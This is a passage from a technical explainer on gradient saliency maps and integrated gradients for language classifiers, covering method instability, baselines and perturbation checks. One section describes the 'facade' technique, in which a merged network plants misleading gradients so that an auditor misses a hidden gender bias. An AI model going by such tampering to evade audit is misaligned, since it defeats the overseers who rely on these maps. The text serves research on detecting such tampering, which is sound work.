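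Anyone who looked at the code would notice two separate networks, so Wang and colleagues also merged them layer by layer. They joined the embeddings end to end, placed both sets of weights in one larger matrix with zeros everywhere else, and kept the attention heads of both. The merged model is the same size as BERT-large and runs on BERT-large's standard code.

The merged model gave the same prediction as the original for 99% of inputs in sentiment analysis and 98% in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often the first word of the text ranked highest when the facade targeted that word.

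| Method | Sentiment, original | Sentiment, merged | Inference, original | Inference, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 0.6% | 98.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 1.1% | 97.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The manipulation was weaker in question answering, where gradient × input ranked the first word highest in 49% of cases. The manipulation also worked on an LSTM.

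This trick differs from adding h to every logit, because Wang and colleagues took the gradient of the loss, which h doesn't affect. The facade has to be steep at the embeddings of real words while its output barely changes from one text to the next. The ripple function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) was an earlier example of a large slope with a small effect. SmoothGrad averages out ripples narrower than its noise, so the facade's steep regions are presumably wider than the noise.

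Wang and colleagues say integrated gradients is resistant because it gives equal scores to any two models with equal outputs on all inputs. I don't think this can be the whole explanation, since plain gradients have the same property. Completeness seems more relevant, because the facade's scores have to add up to the change in its output between the baseline and the input, and that change is small. The protection is only partial. When Wang and colleagues first retrained the original sentiment model to have small gradients, the first word ranked highest in 47.8% of cases even with integrated gradients.

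Wang and colleagues also tried to hide a bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, after removing 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians from the training data. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" scored 15% above the average token in this classifier. They then merged the classifier with the facade from the sentiment task, without training the facade further. The pronouns now scored 56% below the average token, so an auditor who relied on the map could easily have missed the bias. With integrated gradients, the pronouns stayed well above average.

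The misleading map is accurate in a narrow sense, because the facade is part of the model and the map shows its real gradients, but it doesn't explain why the model predicts what it does. Only someone who controls the weights can add a facade, so this should worry an outside auditor much more than a developer examining their own model. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing several kinds of method, including some that don't use gradients.

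### Training the same classifier twice

Retraining a model also changes its saliency map, even when no one intends it to. Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers, each built from a pretrained transformer (BERT, RoBERTa or a smaller version of either) with new layers, called the head, on top. The two classifiers in a pair differed only in the head's random starting weights. Across four datasets, they gave the same prediction for 88–98% of texts.

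For texts on which both models agreed, Zafar and colleagues took the top-scoring quarter of tokens from each map and divided the number of tokens in both selections by the number in either. They made the same comparison between a trained model and an "untrained" one with a random head. The gradient-based methods all used the L2 norm. KernelSHAP, the last method in the table, estimates scores by hiding many combinations of words.

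| Method | Overlap of two trained models | Overlap of trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random selections would overlap by about 14%. An overlap of 68% means that the models share roughly four-fifths of their top tokens. That is decent agreement on average, but it varies a lot between sentences. In one example, both models classified as positive a sentence that calls a movie a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" at heart and says its richer shadings add coloring but no substance. One model's top tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", and the other's included "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly". They shared only "at" and "yarn".

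Some of this difference is probably real. A review often contains several words that support the same verdict, as Zafar and colleagues note, and two models may learn to rely on different ones. KernelSHAP doesn't use gradients at all, and its maps differed between the two trained models about as much as the gradient maps did. (Its scores are estimates, so sampling error could explain part of that.)

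The comparison with untrained models looks worse for gradients. If a random head gives nearly the same ranking, the ranking can't show much about what the classifier learned. But a high overlap is less surprising than it sounds, because only the head of the "untrained" model was untrained. Zafar and colleagues replaced the head of the first trained model but kept its fully trained transformer, while the second trained model's transformer had gone through its own fine-tuning.

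The gradient norm's overlap still needs explaining, because it didn't fall at all while KernelSHAP's fell to 29%. I suspect the transformer largely determines which tokens have large gradients, whatever the head does with its output. If so, the gradient norm partly reflects how the transformer processes text in general, and a high rank is weaker evidence about the particular classification.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports similar instability for attention-based scores. It compared ten variants of a language model and counted how often neighbouring tokens swapped places in the ranking. After light fine-tuning, 14.5% of the pairs swapped in more than a tenth of comparisons. With random noise added to all the weights, which changed them much more, the figure was 88%. The test used only ten sentences, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary.

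### Deleting the lowest-ranked words

People often assume that a model could do without the words that score low in a heatmap. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, using input reduction. They scored each word by gradient × input for the predicted answer's probability, deleted the lowest-scoring word, and repeated both steps for as long as the prediction stayed the same.

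In one example, a model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The procedure cut the question down to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

This was typical, with questions in the reading task shrinking to an average of 2.3 words while the paragraph stayed the same. People scored 80.6% on the full questions and 31.7% on the shortened ones. When Feng and colleagues showed people a shortened question next to one cut to the same length by deleting random words, people preferred the first only 54% of the time.

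A ranking of words in the full question doesn't tell us which words would be enough on their own, because deleting one word changes the scores of the others. Suppose the output is 1 when at least one of two words is present:

f(x_1, x_2) = 1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2).

The gradient is (1 − x_2, 1 − x_1). When both words are present, it is (0, 0), so both words score zero. If we delete the first word, the output stays at 1, but the second word's gradient × input rises from 0 to 1. Neither map is wrong, because the second word was dispensable only while the first was present.

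Feng and colleagues saw shifts like this in real questions, using scores that measure the effect of removing each word. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they deleted only the lowest-scoring word.

A strange ranking is sometimes correct. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest score. The paragraph mentioned two teams, so a person needs that word to answer, but the model's confidence barely changed when it was removed. Feng and colleagues attribute the strange ranking to the model, and I agree. A developer could have learned from the low score that the model barely relied on a word it should have used.

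They attribute the high confidence to the models never having been trained to be unsure about fragments. To test this, they fine-tuned the models to give uncertain answers to the remnants. Accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same (77.4% before and 78.0% after), but the average remnant in the reading task grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect. So a model's behaviour can change a good deal on fragments but little on whole sentences, and input reduction depends on both.

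The remnants may also contain real clues. Feng and colleagues took 150 of them from the inference task, which has three possible answers, and gave them to a model with a different design. It made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time. This suggests that both models had picked up word patterns in the training data that people don't notice. All these models are older than BERT, so the exact numbers probably don't carry over to current ones.

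A facade can also mislead input reduction, which uses the same gradients. In the merged sentiment model that targeted common words like "the", 28% of the remnants consisted entirely of such words, compared with 5% in the original model.

### Different methods on the same model

Different methods can produce different maps for the same model and text. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compares six methods on a DistilBERT model for natural language inference. Four use gradients: the gradient norm, gradient × input, and integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication. The other two, Partition SHAP and LIME, change the input and observe the output.

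For each pair of methods, they gave every token that at least one method had selected as important a score of 1 if both had selected it and 0.5 if only one had. An average of 0.5 therefore means no overlap. The average over all pairs was 0.61, which equals 22% on the overlap measure that Zafar and colleagues used, compared with 68% between two separately trained models with the same method. The tasks and selection rules differ, but changing the method seems to affect the selected tokens more than retraining the model does.

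Agreement between methods rose to 0.69 when Kamp and colleagues compared phrases instead of individual tokens, counting a phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected token. This is partly because methods pick different words from the same phrase. Among nearly 2,000 two-word phrases that several methods had selected, such as "the ships", the gradient norm almost always picked the noun, while gradient × input picked "the" about half the time.

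I'm less sure that the methods agree better about phrases once chance is taken into account, because phrases are also easier to agree on by chance. Kamp and colleagues put chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, assuming that each method selects four tokens. But the selection rule that produced the observed agreement of 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases often selected more than four. They also ran a check that accounts for this by shuffling each method's own scores. Agreement with the shuffled scores, averaged over the six methods, was about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so the observed agreement is about 0.03 above chance in both cases.

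The average also combines pairs of methods with very different levels of agreement. Partition SHAP and LIME agreed at 0.78 on tokens. Gradient × input and the unmultiplied version of integrated gradients often agreed with other methods no better than with their own shuffled scores. About a tenth of the tokens these two methods selected were punctuation marks, which are unlikely to help with this task. Kamp and colleagues suggest that such scores may indicate roughly where the evidence is without identifying the exact word.

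They cautiously treat agreement between methods as a sign of faithfulness, because a result found in several independent ways is more likely to be right. But these methods aren't independent. Partition SHAP and LIME both change the input, so they could share the same mistakes. The gradient norm measures sensitivity and gradient × input measures contribution, so those two should disagree to some extent. Their disagreement doesn't discredit either one, but a description of a word as "the most important" is incomplete unless it names the method.

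### Rephrased prompts

Studies of recent language models often test stability under harmless changes to the prompt. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one token to the end of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. The method scores tokens by changing the prompt and observing the output, so gradients can't be the only source of instability.

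In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) rewrote active sentences as passive ones and compared the rankings of matching words. On a 14-billion-parameter model, their own method, which includes second derivatives, gave more stable rankings than integrated gradients and the other methods tested. The result would be more convincing if another group confirmed it.

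A change in the scores is hard to interpret if the output has changed too. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only cases where the output stayed the same. They duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of the prompts for GPT-2, a small and old model. They tested attention and a method that removes parts of the prompt, but not gradients. Across 20 examples, the rank correlation between the scores before and after the changes was 0.68 for attention and 0.81 for the removal method.

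Their more interesting finding is that a stable ranking can be uninformative. In one example, the removal method gave 92% of the total score to the question and almost nothing to the passages with the evidence. Removing the question ruins the answer however the passages are worded, so that ranking will be very stable, but a developer can't learn from it which passage the model used. Their own method had a rank correlation of only 0.31. They defend this by arguing that a passage should lose credit when someone adds a copy of it. I find that reasonable, because a copy makes the original less necessary, as in the example with two words.

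### Lower numerical precision

Many people run language models in quantised form, with each weight stored in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Quantisation often has little effect on accuracy, but *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) warns that accuracy can stay the same even when many individual predictions change, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. So before asking why the saliency maps of the original and quantised models differ, one should check that both models make the same predictions on the text.

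The clearest measurements of the maps themselves come from image classifiers. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared explanations before and after reducing the weights from full precision to 4 bits. With LIME, the correlation between the two was 0.98 for DenseNet-161 and 0.28 for MobileNet-V2, so there is probably no general rule for how much precision a map needs.

There is good evidence that quantisation changes the internal features of language models. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) applied one fixed sparse autoencoder to the same tokens before and after quantisation. In Gemma-2-2B with 6-bit weights, 48.7% of the features became noticeably less similar to the originals, though none were destroyed. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that the number of high-scoring neurons rose after quantisation in Phi-2 and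 Qwen-3B but fell in Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B.

These results concern features and neurons, so we can't infer from them how much a gradient heatmap over words would change. But they make it plausible that any change would reflect a real difference inside the model. A developer who deploys a 4-bit model should compute the map on that model, or at least compare the two models' maps on a few texts before relying on the full-precision one.

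## What does integrated gradients repair, and what does it leave?

A developer can compute a heatmap on exactly the model in use and still miss the word that decided the answer, because a gradient describes only how the output responds close to the actual input. Take a model with a single number as input and the output

f(x) = min(x, 1),

which rises with x up to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is 0 too. Yet the input fixed the output, which would have been 0 instead of 1 at x = 0. The usual name for this is saturation. A sentiment classifier that is already certain about a review may treat "superb" in the same way, since weakening the word slightly changes nothing.

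Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function to show what plain gradients miss, and proposed integrated gradients as the repair. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′. It averages the gradients along the straight line between the two and multiplies the average by the distance:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

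where α runs from 0 to 1. For text, i runs over the entries of the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum over its own entries.

With a baseline of 0, the path in the example runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0), as completeness requires. With a baseline of 1, the gradient is 0 along the whole path and the score is 0, which equals f(2) − f(1).

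Both scores are correct. One measures the change in output from x = 0 to x = 2, where the output is 1, and the other measures the change from x = 1 to x = 2, which is zero. The baseline sets the input used for comparison, just as a contrastive target sets the alternative answer. A heatmap is therefore incomplete unless both its baseline and its target are stated.

The method also repairs two earlier examples. With a baseline of (0, 0), the two redundant words in 1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2) score 0.5 each instead of 0. For the ripple x + 0.01·sin(1000x), the exact score at x = 1 from a baseline of 0 is 1.008.

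### Too few steps

In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the path, ending at the input. For min(x, 1) with m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two of them have a gradient of 1, so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points it is 0.96. With a single point and a baseline of zero, the method reduces to gradient × input, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out.

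Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a recurrent translation model because it was so nonlinear. More recently, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both text and images as input, used only 8.

Approximating the integral with evenly spaced points can fail badly. In the recurrent network h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t), a first input of 2 fixes the final state at 0.96. The exact integrated gradients score from a baseline of 0 is also 0.96, as it should be. But near 0 every step doubles the gradient, so nearly all of the rise in the final state happens as the first input moves from 0 to a few millionths. A thousand evenly spaced points would all miss this rise and fall where the final state barely changes, giving a computed score of about 0.

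The error shows up in a completeness check, because the scores should add up to 0.96 and don't. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum every time and using more interpolation points if it is off. The check covers only the total, so a map can pass and still divide the output among the words in an unhelpful way.

### What the axioms establish

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the method from axioms because they found that no experiment could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. One axiom, sensitivity, says that if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output also differs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Another, implementation invariance, says that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores. Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms, while plain gradients fail sensitivity at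 x = 2 and layer-wise relevance propagation fails implementation invariance.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that a set of axioms can be strict enough that only one method satisfies it. Completeness alone does not single out integrated gradients, because any steady path from the baseline to the input gives scores that satisfy it. For the product x_1·x_2, moving x_1 from 0 to 1 first and then x_2 gives x_1 a score of 0 and x_2 the full score of 1. Integrated gradients uses the straight line, which is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values.

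Averaging over several paths can also treat the inputs equally. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x_1, x_2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x_1 the whole score of 1, because x_1 is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched from their baseline values, and give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective. A developer might well prefer the equal split, because setting either input to zero removes the whole output.

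### Joint effects and mixed features

Sundararajan and colleagues also say that they haven't addressed interactions between inputs. Here are three functions of two positions, each of which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1).

| Output | What it takes | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1·x_2 | Both positions | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (x_1 + x_2)/2 | Each adds half | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
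| 1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2) | Either position | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

For the product, the gradient at the point (α, α) on the path is also (α, α), so each input's gradient averages 0.5 over the path. The scores no longer count the output twice, so they work better as shares of a total. But they are the same for all three functions. Gradient × input gives the wrong total for two of the three, which at least hints that the functions differ. Completeness removes that hint by making the scores add up to the right total in every case.

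Pair scores such as Integrated Hessians can recover part of this information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead scores the attention links between pairs of tokens, using a mechanism similar to integrated gradients.

The features at one position stay mixed as well. With ḡ for the average gradient along the path, the earlier sum over features becomes

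ḡ·(x − x′) = (a_1 − a′_1)(ḡ·d_1) + … + (a_n − a′_n)(ḡ·d_n),

where a′_k is the strength of feature k in the baseline.

The baseline's own features therefore also contribute to the sum. Suppose the target is the logit for "positive", the feature "negative in tone" has an average gradient of −2, and the baseline vector has that feature at strength 0.5. A neutral word then gets (0 − 0.5) × (−2) = +1.0, and the heatmap shows it as evidence for a positive review only because the baseline is more negative than the word.

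### No neutral baseline for text

A black image is a reasonable baseline for photographs, but black pixels equal that baseline and so score zero. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that integrated gradients misses black regions even when the prediction depends on them. Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image, and researchers have used at least five substitutes.

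Sundararajan and colleagues used the zero vector as the baseline, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes the padding token, which fills short texts to a fixed length, as the typical choice. *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers zero, padding, the mask token and the mean of all embeddings for a single model, RoBERTa.

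The choice of baseline can change the ranking even in a linear model. For f = x_1 + 2x_2 at the input (3, 1), a baseline of 0 in both positions gives scores of 3 and 2, while a baseline of −2 in both gives 5 and 6, so the second position now ranks first.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask token as the baseline, since it replaces missing words when models like BERT are trained. Training doesn't adjust the padding embedding, so that embedding could be close to those of some words by chance. GPT-type models usually have no mask token, and according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), they have never learned to treat any vector as an absence of information.

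That work uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask embedding comes close to meaning "nothing known here". The work also describes the path from mask to word as a series of states the model was trained on. This seems true only of the two ends, because the model was never trained on a vector halfway between them, just as a DNA model is never trained on a base that is half A and half C.

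*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) builds on the same kind of model, which writes a text over many steps, and produces a separate map for each step. The baseline masks the whole prompt, so the scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt at that step. This is probably the clearest meaning anyone has given to the sum of the scores in text. However, the method scores vectors at inner layers, where a position already holds information from other words, so a position's score doesn't always measure the contribution of the word at that position.

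The black-pixel problem takes another form in inner layers. *LIG* (2026), which applies integrated gradients within each transformer layer, tries the receiving token's own vector as the baseline for all the other tokens. That token's score for itself is then zero by construction, so the method has to estimate it separately.

### Points on the path that are not words

Even with a good baseline, most points on the path lie between word embeddings. Liu and colleagues tried a version of integrated gradients with a zero baseline on the text about a person's politics. It gave so much weight to the earliest tokens that "Columbia", the main influence in their own map, no longer stood out. They found large gradients near the zero end of the path, where the inputs look least like text, and concluded that the method "performs poorly for LLMs".

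Normalisation layers may explain those large gradients. If the divisor in the earlier normalisation example includes a constant of 0.00001 under the square root, the output passes 95% of its final value within the first 0.2% of the path from zero. The scores then reflect how the model behaves on vectors a few thousandths as long as real ones. Skip connections complicate this in a full model. One heatmap is weak evidence about language models in general, but it is a good reason to check the zero vector before using it as a baseline.

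*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to words. The procedure starts from the actual word and picks a nearby word from the vocabulary. It adjusts any coordinate of that word's vector that falls outside the range between the current vector and the baseline, uses the result as the next point on the path, and repeats from the chosen word. The gradients along this path still satisfy completeness. For DistilBERT on short film reviews, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227.

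The new paths gave better results than integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The evidence that closeness to words was the reason is weaker. The correlation between distance and quality averaged 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine combinations, and picking the intermediate words at random from the whole vocabulary worked nearly as well. On long film reviews, masking the top fifth of the words lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 0.45 with integrated gradients, 0.83 with random intermediate words and 0.88 with the best search.

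Adding points to these paths reduced the error in the total from 4.9% to 1.9% but made the rankings slightly worse, so a more accurate total does not guarantee a better ranking.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) changes the search by first placing evenly spaced points on the straight line and then moving each to a suitable word nearby, which keeps the path close to that line.

### Moving one word at a time

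Enguehard raises a different objection to the straight path. All the words move together, so the halfway point is a sentence of blended words whose meaning may have little to do with the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients takes each word in turn and moves it from the mask token to its real embedding while keeping the other words fixed.

The table gives Enguehard's results on short film reviews. Each number is the average drop in the probability of the predicted class after removing the top fifth of the words, so higher is better. Gradient × input uses no baseline and serves as a control.

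| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.440 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

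Changing the baseline from padding to the mask token improved integrated gradients more than the discretized path had. With the mask token, the straight-line path beats the discretized path on all three models, which undermines the idea that points between words were the main problem. The sequential version does best throughout and depends least on the baseline. These results come from English sentiment classification with three closely related models.

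By completeness, a word's total sequential score equals the model's output minus its output with that one word masked. A single extra run of the model gives this number exactly, without gradients. The integral adds only a breakdown over the entries of the embedding, which a heatmap discards. Enguehard's comparison doesn't include plain masking. Its test also removes words, so it favours a method that estimates the effect of removing them, which makes the result less surprising.

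The sequential method has the same strengths and weaknesses as masking one word at a time. For the functions above, its scores are 1 and 1 for the product, 0.5 and 0.5 for the average, and 0 and 0 when either position is enough. These scores separate the three cases, but the method can miss both of two redundant words. Enguehard also rescales the scores to a common length, which makes the product and the average indistinguishable again. The scores also no longer add up to the output. With BERT, their sum differed from the output by 4.8 on average, compared with 0.3 for integrated gradients.

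The sequential version needs more computing for longer texts, since every word needs its own path. Scoring 2,000 long reviews for BERT took about five days on one graphics card. With 10 points per word instead of 50, the sequential version still did slightly better than integrated gradients with 250 points, and on short sentences it needed about the same amount of computing.

### An impossibility theorem

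*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, including integrated gradients, can fail completely when an input's score is used to predict how a model's output changes if that input changes by a limited amount and the others stay the same. People often want this kind of prediction. A loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval.

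The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem also requires that the baseline lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the user know nothing about the model that rules out bends in the function between that range and the baseline. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to bend in this way.

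Three single-input models are enough to show the core of the proof. In each, the input is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Effect of raising the input slightly | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | Output rises | 1 |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | No effect | 1 |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | Output falls | 1 |

Completeness ties the score to the output at two points, the input and the baseline, but doesn't constrain the slope at the input. One can therefore choose any behaviour near the input and any score, then change the function elsewhere so that the model has both. If the output depends on only one feature, that feature gets the whole difference in output between the two points and the rest get zero. Because attributions are linear, adding such functions together extends the argument to many features.

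Any rule that uses only the score to decide whether raising the input raises the output must give the same verdict on x/2 and min(x, 3 − x), which have the same score, so it's wrong about one of them. If the rule is randomized, its chances of being right on the two models add up to 1, so it can't do better than a coin toss on both. This is the sense of "no better than random guessing", since Bilodeau and colleagues judge a rule by its worst case over all the models the user might have. The theorem doesn't imply that the scores are wrong half the time on the models people actually train.

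To see what happens outside the worst case, they trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients was close to chance in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was clearly better than chance on images. Because the image tests used single pixels, which rarely matter much, and no language models were tested, it is still unknown how often the failure occurs for words.

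All common methods still describe a linear model correctly, and a plain gradient reliably shows the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. Integrated gradients divides up the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. That difference is a meaningful quantity, although the product example shows that a word's share of it isn't the effect of removing the word. The theorem concerns conclusions drawn from scores alone, so it doesn't apply to using scores to pick a few candidates and then running the model to test them.

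### Choosing tokens for steering

The most encouraging evidence for integrated gradients in recent language models also comes from using the scores to pick candidates. In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use the method to find the tokens that push a model towards good or bad answers. They compute the scores for the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a worse one. They take the three highest-scoring tokens and the three lowest, replace each group with the baseline in turn, and record how the hidden vectors at the end of the text change. From 50 examples, they compute one direction per layer and add it to the model's hidden vectors while it generates text.

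They repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with other ways of choosing the tokens. The table shows the model's accuracy on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text.

| Tokens chosen by | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Faithfulness to text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 38.5% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| Plain gradient | 41.7% | 55.3% | 69.1% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1% | 58.3% | 71.1% | 58.2% |
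| Integrated gradients | 47.4% | 60.9% | 70.9% | 59.8% |

The choice of tokens clearly matters, and integrated gradients has the best average even though the calculation used only five points on the path. In a separate check, removing the tokens with the most negative scores shifted the model towards the preferred answer, and removing those with the most positive scores shifted it away. So the signs of the scores were informative about these models.

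Integrated gradients beat SmoothGrad by only 1.6 points on average, and SmoothGrad was slightly ahead on one of the three tests. The comparison covers a single model. It also leaves out gradient × input, so some of the lead over the plain gradient may come from multiplying by the embedding's distance from the baseline rather than from averaging along a path. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the quality of the scores can depend on the model and the baseline.

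This success doesn't conflict with the theorem. The procedure replaces the chosen tokens with the baseline, which is close to the comparison in integrated gradients. The accuracy tests also don't rely on the scores. The procedure pools 50 examples into one direction per layer, so mistakes in individual maps can cancel out, which can't happen when someone looks at the top-ranked token in a single sentence.

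## How can changing the input check a gradient ranking?

Someone who reads the heatmap of a single sentence can't cancel its mistakes by pooling fifty examples, but they can change the sentence and run the model again. Such a perturbation check compares the target f for the original input x with the target for a changed input x̃:

effect = f(x) − f(x̃).

The effect of a change to the input is the output before the change minus the output after it, so a positive effect means that the original wording raised the target output. In "The film was not good", deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Masking "not" puts a filler in its place, such as the mask token or a vector of zeros, so no real word comes between "was" and "good". Replacing "not" with "very" gives another fluent sentence. These three effects can differ a lot, so an effect is hard to interpret without knowing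 which change produced it.

Because the check uses the model's actual output and not a slope, saturation doesn't hide an effect.

### When a single deletion changes nothing

Removing one word at a time can still mislead. Take the function f(x_1, x_2) = max(x_1, x_2) at the input (1, 1).

| Removed | Output after | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 0 |
| x_2 | max(1, 0) = 1 | 0 |
| Both | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 |

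A classifier may behave the same way on a review that calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", staying certain if either word is deleted but changing its answer if both are. The model may therefore use a word even if deleting it alone has little effect. It helps to delete the top-ranked word together with the next few in the ranking, or to keep the top one and delete the others. In the example above, x_1 alone still gives an output of 1.

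At (1, 0.9), the gradient of this function is (1, 0), so gradient × input gives x_1 a score of 1, but removing x_1 lowers the output by only 0.1. Both methods rank x_1 first, but their scores for it differ by a factor of ten.

### Changing one property of the word

Deleting the word at a position tests whether that position matters, while replacing it with a word that differs in a single property tests whether that property matters.

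Suppose a language model has read "The heroines in the film", the target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and "heroines" ranks first. The word is plural, feminine and positive in tone, and any of these properties could explain its score. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Text | Target | Property tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heroines in the film | 4.0 | – | – |
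| The heroine in the film | −3.0 | Number | 7.0 |
| The heroes in the film | 3.9 | Gender | 0.1 |
| The villains in the film | 3.7 | Tone, compared with "heroes" | 0.2 |
| The heroines in the films | 4.2 | Number of the other noun | −0.2 |

English has no everyday word that changes only the tone of "heroines", so the test for tone compares "heroes" with "villains". With these figures, the model responds to "heroines" almost entirely because it is plural. Deleting the word would leave "The in the film", which would mix the effects of number, gender and tone with the effect of broken grammar.

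The earlier sum over features explains why this works. If x′ is the vector of the replacement, the gradient's estimate of the effect is g·(x − x′). When the two words share every feature except feature k, the other terms cancel and the estimate becomes

(a_k − a′_k)(g·d_k),

where a_k and a′_k are the strengths of feature k in the two words. This isolates one term of the sum without anyone having to know the direction d_k. A single gradient gives such an estimate for every possible replacement, and one more run of the model shows whether a given estimate is right.

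Real word pairs always differ in more than one feature. "Heroines" and "heroine" also differ in how common they are and perhaps in how many tokens they take up, so repeating the test with "queens" and "queen" or "actresses" and "actress" is useful. Other words in the sentence can also mark grammatical number. If only the noun in "These heroines" is changed, it no longer agrees with "these", and the model may still assign a higher probability to "are" because of "these".

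The replacement also determines what the test can explain. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour. It uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". If the changed sentence contains a random name instead, the test can explain why the model preferred the right name to a random one, but not why it produced a name at all.

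### Removing the top-ranked words as a group

To evaluate a whole ranking, researchers often remove the top-ranked 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the tokens and average the drops in the log-probability of the original answer. This average is usually called the AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve". Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30 after the three removals. The drops are ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41, ln(0.90/0.45) = 0.69 and ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.10, so the AOPC is 0.73. This should be compared with the AOPC from removing the same number of random tokens from the same text, because in some texts the answer's probability drops sharply whichever tokens are removed.

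Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two related measures based on the probability p of the predicted answer:
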